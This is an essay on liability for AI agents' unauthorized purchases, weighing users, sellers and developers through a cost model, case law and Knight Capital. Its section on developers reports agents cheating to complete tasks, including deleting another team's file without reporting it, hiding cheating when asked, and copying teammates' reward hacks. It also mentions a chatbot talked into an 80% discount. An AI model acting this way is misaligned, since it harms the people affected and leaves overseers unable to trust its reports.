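In his model, a buyer can order goods directly or through an agent, who is cheaper but sometimes orders the wrong thing. The chance of a mistake, *f*, falls as either the buyer or the seller spends more on care (*c<sub>p</sub>* and *c<sub>t</sub>*, respectively), though each extra dollar reduces it less than the last. If one mistake costs *X*, the aim is to minimize *fX* + *c<sub>p</sub>* + *c<sub>t</sub>*.

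If mistaken orders always bind the buyer, the seller has no reason to take care, and if they never do, the buyer has none. Splitting the loss gives both some reason, but too little, because someone who bears half of a $6,000 loss will not spend $4,000 to prevent it. Rasmusen takes two better solutions from the economist Bengt Holmström. A court could make each side bear the whole loss, by fining whichever side had lost nothing, or it could look at how careful each side had been. Contract law seldom does either, so he settles for asking who could have avoided the mistake more cheaply.

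The buyer is usually best placed to prevent an agent's mistakes, because the buyer chooses the agent, gives it instructions and can spread the cost of testing it over many purchases. But the seller is present when the agent makes the deal. In Rasmusen's example, a seller lists a refrigerator at $400, and an agent offers $700 to have it slightly sooner. The seller can easily see that something is wrong, so the buyer should not have to pay. If the agent had offered $450, the seller would have had little reason for suspicion, and the buyer should pay. Under this rule, buyers would be liable for their agents' small mistakes but not for gross ones.

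Rasmusen leaves the agent out of the calculation because human agents are usually too poor to pay or too hard to sue. An AI agent's developer, however, can often pay. The developer also trains and tests the agent, which is part of the job that Rasmusen gives to the buyer.

Chopra and White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents*, divide the errors of artificial agents into three kinds and ask who could have prevented each. In a specification error, the software correctly follows rules that somebody got wrong. In an induction error, software with some discretion wrongly generalizes from deals its user accepted to one the user would have rejected. The third kind is a malfunction. The table applies these categories to current AI agents.

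| Error | Example | Probable least-cost avoider |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The user asks for a trip to Paris and does not mention Texas | User |
| Induction | The firm has approved several $8,000 orders, and the agent infers that $40,000 is acceptable | Developer, unless the firm could easily have set a limit |
| Malfunction | The agent skips a confirmation step that the developer promised | Developer |
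| Any of these, if the seller can see it | The agent offers $700 for the $400 refrigerator | Seller |

Induction errors are the hardest to assign because both the developer's training and the user's instructions contribute to them. They are probably also common, since people use AI agents to avoid spelling everything out.

### A model with invented numbers

The choice of rule affects who takes care. Suppose one order in 1,000 goes wrong as badly as the office chair order did. Each bad order loses $6,000 if the seller takes the goods back and $12,000 if the user has to keep them, an average of $6 or $12 per order placed.

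The developer can spend $2 an order on testing and training, which cuts errors tenfold. The seller can instead check each order with the user for $4, or the user can confirm each order, which takes $5 worth of time. Either of these checks stops every bad order.

| Who takes care | Total cost per order if bad orders are unwound | Total cost per order if bad orders are enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $6.00 | $12.00 |
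| Developer | $2.60 | $3.20 |
| Seller | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| User | $5.00 | $5.00 |

If unauthorized orders do not bind users, the seller pays $4 for a check to avoid an average loss of $6. The check costs $1.40 more than developer care would have cost in total. Users have no reason to pay extra for a careful agent, because they lose nothing when a careless one makes a mistake.

If the orders bind users, a user would rather buy a careful agent, at a total cost of $3.20, than confirm every order, at a cost of $5. But users who cannot tell which agents are careful will not pay $2 more for a promise that an agent is careful, so they will confirm every order.

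If the developer has to pay for unwinding a transaction, it compares $6 with $2.60 and takes care. This works even if nobody else knows which agents are careful.

That last result depends on developers paying for bad orders. A developer that pays for all of them saves $5.40 an order in compensation by taking care, so spending $2 an order on care is worthwhile only if the developer pays for at least 37% of bad orders. If the developer's terms cap each claim at $2,400, that share rises to about 93%, and with a $100 cap care is never worthwhile.

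The ranking of the rules also changes with the assumptions. The following table gives the total cost per order when each party chooses its cheapest response. A developer who has to pay can also make its users confirm orders.

| Assumption | Order does not bind the user | Order binds, and care is visible | Order binds, and care is not visible | Developer pays for unwinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $4.00 | $3.20 | $5.00 | $2.60 |
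| One error in 10,000 orders | $0.60 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $0.60 |
| One error in 100 orders | $4.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| A seller's check costs 50 cents | $0.50 | $3.20 | $5.00 | $2.60 |
| Goods made to order, so that unwinding loses $20,000 | $4.00 | $3.20 | $5.00 | $4.00 |

When agents are very reliable, nobody takes extra care under any rule, and a rule that unwinds the few bad orders is cheapest. When agents are very unreliable, too many errors remain even if developers take care, so somebody has to check each order. If sellers can check orders cheaply, reversibility is the best rule by a wide margin. Cheap checks are a realistic possibility if sellers' computers can read a signed spending limit, but the saving comes from the seller's check rather than from a better agent.

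The $2 figure probably overstates the cost of care for large developers, who do most of the work once for all users. A testing program that costs $2 million adds $2 to each order if there are a million orders, but only two cents if there are 100 million. At two cents an order, even a small risk of having to pay would justify the work. A small developer could not spread the cost of the same program over as many orders.

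### Would sellers put pressure on developers?

The first premise holds if the seller must give a full refund. If a court lets the seller deduct its costs, the user pays the $6,000 and the seller loses little. Current law also binds users to most ordinary-looking orders through apparent authority, so the argument requires a change in the law. Legislators might hesitate to make that change because, as Desai and Riedl explain, third parties could never rely on agents if principals could keep profitable deals and disavow bad ones.

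The best evidence for the second premise is how banks reacted when the House of Lords held in Hazell that councils' interest rate swaps were void. They largely stopped making swaps with English councils. In 1991 the Bank of England set up a Legal Risk Review Committee to look for similar uncertainties in other financial markets. Banks also relied on lawyers' opinions about whether public bodies had the power to make a contract. The Irish bank that later lost its swaps with two Norwegian municipalities had got such an opinion from a Norwegian law firm, but the opinion was wrong. So banks did demand proof and refuse business, which fits the premise, though the proof was not always reliable.

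These contracts were large enough to justify a lawyer's fee, but an order for chairs is not. The swaps cases also cannot support the third premise, because a council either had the power to make a swap or did not, and no supplier could have fixed the problem by building something better.

Sellers might pass their demands on to developers through prices. If a seller could tell careful agents from careless ones, it could add $4 to each order from a careless agent, to cover the check, and only 60 cents to each order from a careful one. The $3.40 difference would exceed the $2 cost of developer care, so users would choose careful agents and the total cost would fall to $2.60. Reversibility would then encourage developers to build more careful agents, as its supporters hope.

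Few sellers could do this today. Some AI agents do not identify themselves, and a seller that recognizes an agent by name still does not know its error rate. A small shop would need years to find out. Even after 1,000 orders from a careless agent, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the shop had seen no bad order. Large marketplaces and card networks process enough orders to measure error rates, and they have more bargaining power with developers.

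Certification could give smaller sellers the same information. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a user, an AI agent provider and a platform that the agent needs to enter. If the platform can shut agents out at will, users and providers invest too little, because they could lose access after spending the money. If users have an unconditional right to send agents in, providers invest too little in safety, because other people bear part of the harm. Zhang and Xu would therefore protect access only for agents that meet verifiable standards, such as clear authorization and audit records. Their simulations illustrate the idea and do not measure any real market. Still, the third premise is weak mainly because sellers cannot see what they are dealing with, and a certificate would address that.

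Sellers may also ask for signed mandates instead of more careful agents. A mandate with a $10,000 maximum lets a checkout program reject a $40,000 order, which prevents the loss but doesn't make the agent any less error-prone. If most sellers rejected such orders automatically, the developer would have less reason to improve the agent.

### How much can developers prevent?

There is good evidence that AI agents differ greatly in how well they respect limits. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

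Cheating in this test includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. An agent that makes an unauthorized purchase similarly completes its task by a means its user would have rejected.

The highest rate is almost 80 times the lowest, compared with the tenfold improvement assumed in the model. Since the agents faced the same scenarios, differences between users cannot explain the gap. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8%, so one company can evidently produce both fairly careful and very careless agents. This strongly supports the view that developers' choices matter.

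The scores are weaker support for the fourth premise, which concerns cost. They do not show what it cost to reach 0.8%, or how often any of these agents buys things without permission. Nor do they show that legal pressure produced the better results, since developers have other reasons to want agents that follow instructions. The scores are also quite uncertain because there were only 25 scenarios. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

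Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in a British government test cheated on cybersecurity tasks and that most did not admit it when asked.

An agent's behavior also depends on how people use it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% did if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. Most copied the cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. A firm that runs a team of purchasing agents could therefore get worse results than the agents' individual scores suggest. If the agents share a record of past orders, cancelling one bad order might not stop other agents from repeating it.

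Users can also prevent some errors with little effort. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found that the strictest instruction against cheating reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. A developer could add the same instruction for every user and, unlike most users, test whether it increased cheating.

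A more basic objection is that developers cannot fully control what they build. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares training an AI agent to writing an incomplete contract. The designer cannot specify the right reward for every situation, so it cannot be sure what the agent is optimizing. This limits how far any legal rule can reduce errors. But a developer that cannot predict what its agent will try to buy can still cap how much the agent can pay, and it understands the agent at least as well as users and sellers do.

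On balance, the developer is probably the least-cost avoider of malfunctions and many induction errors, but not of errors that result from missing information.

### Knight Capital and trades that stood

Stock markets offer some evidence about the opposite rule, under which trades made by automated mistake usually bind. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed new software on seven of the eight servers that routed its orders. On the eighth, the change reactivated an old program, which sent millions of unintended orders. In about 45 minutes Knight bought and sold nearly 400 million shares in 154 stocks. It lost more than $460 million, and outside investors had to rescue it within a week.

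American exchanges can cancel "clearly erroneous" trades. Under the rules at the time, when an event affected 20 or more stocks, an exchange normally cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the earlier price. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in six stocks and let the rest stand. Its rule resembles Rasmusen's answer to the refrigerator problem, because a trader can undo gross errors but bears the loss from smaller ones. A numerical threshold also lets the other side work out quickly which trades are at risk, which is harder under the law of mistake.

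Knight had built the software it used, so it bore the loss as both developer and user. That gave it about as strong a reason to take care as any rule can provide, but the mistake still happened. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, later found that no second technician had reviewed the installation and that Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the problem before trading opened, but nobody had acted on them.

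One failure does not show how many mistakes the same threat prevented at other firms. We also cannot know what Knight would have done if it had expected to cancel its trades, though it seems unlikely to have been more careful. But the case shows that a company may neglect inexpensive precautions even when its survival depends on them. Rather than rely on the trading loss alone, the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to have risk controls in place before orders reach the market.

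### How many acts can users undo?

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. About 79% involved either no real damage or a loss the user could recover. Another 17.1% were costly to recover from, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. These figures fit the fifth premise but are weak evidence for it. The reports are unverified, a language model assigned the ratings, and the sources include sites where programmers discuss software, so the reports may have little to do with shopping.

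The premise may also matter less than it seems. If a user does not have to pay for advertising that has already run, the advertising company has at least as much reason to check the agent's authority as the chair seller does, because it cannot take back what it supplied.

The threat of reversal fails when nobody pursues the loss or nobody can find the recipient. Geoffrey Fowler was unlikely to sue over $31.43 worth of eggs, so a right to cancel would have put little pressure on the shop. If an agent made a million bad purchases costing $20 each, users would lose $20 million, and almost none of them would go to court. Automatic refunds through card networks could deal with such cases better than contract law. The threat also doesn't affect a fraudster paid in cryptocurrency, who has no reason to ask whether the agent had authority.

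### How reversibility could backfire

Users have less reason to give clear instructions, set limits or choose a good agent if they can undo any unauthorized purchase, or if the developer always pays for it. Suppose developer liability makes users careless enough that errors double. The total cost in the model then rises from $2.60 to $3.20, which is also the total when users are bound by bad orders but can see which agents are careful. Leaving users with a small part of each loss, as the $50 liability limit on credit cards does, would reduce this problem.

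Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, uses the same reasoning to argue that businesses should stand by what their customer service chatbots promise. A business chooses the chatbot, sets its procedures and can monitor it, whereas a customer cannot tell which promises the business has authorized. Her answer to the objection that this would slow innovation is that the law should not subsidize innovation that works only by shifting costs to consumers. Her argument is persuasive for honest customers like Jake Moffatt, who relied on Air Canada's chatbot. It is less persuasive for her opening example, in which a customer reportedly spent an hour talking a small British business's chatbot into an 80% discount, because that customer could have avoided the problem more easily than anyone.

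Sellers might also respond to reversibility by refusing to deal with AI agents. In the model, a seller that earns $3 on an order cannot afford a $4 check or an average loss of $6, so it would do better to refuse agents. Sellers of expensive goods could absorb the cost, but many grocers could not. Rasmusen accepts that refusing agents can be right when they are unreliable and hard to check. However, a seller that cannot tell agents apart would also turn away the careful ones. A large platform could also use the risk of cancelled orders as an excuse to exclude agents that compete with its own.

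Developers might prefer vague mandates. If liability depends on whether a purchase was unauthorized, developers can avoid it most easily by having users authorize nearly everything. A developer could ask each new user to approve "any purchase reasonably related to your requests", and few would read the clause. Sellers would welcome the clause too, because a mandate without limits protects them from cancellation. Far fewer of the agent's mistakes would then count as unauthorized, even though the agent would be no more careful.

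Courts could resist this by reading general permissions narrowly. *Acting with AI* (2026), a proposal on liability for harm caused by AI agents, gives the example of a user who asks for meetings and speaking opportunities at Davos, and whose agent agrees to pay for a sponsorship. Under the proposal, such a general request should not authorize a five-figure commitment, and a court would ask whether the interface gave the user a meaningful chance to verify the payment first. A user who knowingly gave the agent blanket power to make payments might share the blame. This way of dividing blame seems sensible, but it would be hard to apply if developers put the blanket permission in their standard terms.

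### Caps, confirmation steps, insurance and direct liability

Other measures could make agents more careful without changing whether their contracts bind. The next table adds these measures to the model, which assumes that the parties unwind any bad orders. The model also assumes that a spending cap prevents half the losses but costs 10 cents an order, because it sometimes blocks a purchase the user wanted. One order in ten is assumed to be large, and large orders are assumed to cause nine-tenths of the losses.

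| Measure | Total cost per order | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | $3.10 | Wrong purchases below the cap |
| User confirms every order | $5.00 | Nothing, if users read what they confirm |
| User confirms large orders only | $1.10 | Small errors |
| Insurance, if premiums reflect care | $2.60, plus the insurer's costs | Errors that developer care does not prevent |
| Direct liability, with developer care | $2.60 | The same |

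A cap on each order is not enough, even if the payment system enforces it. Stern and Greenwood mention an agent that uses up a customer's credit on duplicate Xbox orders, each of which might be below the cap. A daily spending limit would stop that, and a similar limit on Knight's overall trading could have ended its losses within minutes. When one agent passes work to another, the limit also has to apply to the second agent. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* describes a Google DeepMind proposal to attach a statement of permitted authority to each stage of an agent's plan.

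Confirming only large orders is the cheapest measure in the table. The user spends 50 cents an order on average and still loses 60 cents to errors in small orders. If bad orders bind the user, the total rises to $1.70, still well below the $3.20 for a carefully trained agent. Unlike training, a confirmation step is easy for users to see, so it could attract buyers even without a change in the law.

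These figures depend on people reading what they approve. The investor who received 72 unwanted eggs apparently checked out the cart himself, so confirmation steps will miss some errors. Such steps also suit a household better than a firm whose agent places hundreds of orders an hour. Tech Policy Press quotes a warning that human review "does not stop machine-speed failures" and at best explains them afterwards. This is a strong objection to reviewing orders after payment, but a weaker one to holding a few large orders until somebody approves them.

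Insurance could help when users and sellers cannot recognize careful agents. Before adding its own costs, an insurer would charge $6 an order for a careless agent and 60 cents for a careful one, and the difference would pay for the developer's care. An insurer sees claims from thousands of users and can test an agent before covering it, so it can estimate error rates better than a small shop can. But premiums will not reflect care until insurers have reliable data on purchases, and a careful developer gains nothing if insurers charge every developer the same premium.

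Direct liability has the advantage of letting the developer choose the precaution. A developer that expected to pay could add a confirmation step for large orders and reduce the total to $1.10, instead of spending $2 on care. This again depends on the developer paying for enough of the bad orders.

Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), considers holding agents built for a particular field to a higher standard of care than general-purpose ones. He worries that companies with fewer resources might then take over the specialized work and build less reliable agents. A strict rule for dedicated shopping agents could have this effect if general assistants could make the same purchases under a looser rule. Applying the same duty of care to any agent that can spend money would avoid that problem.
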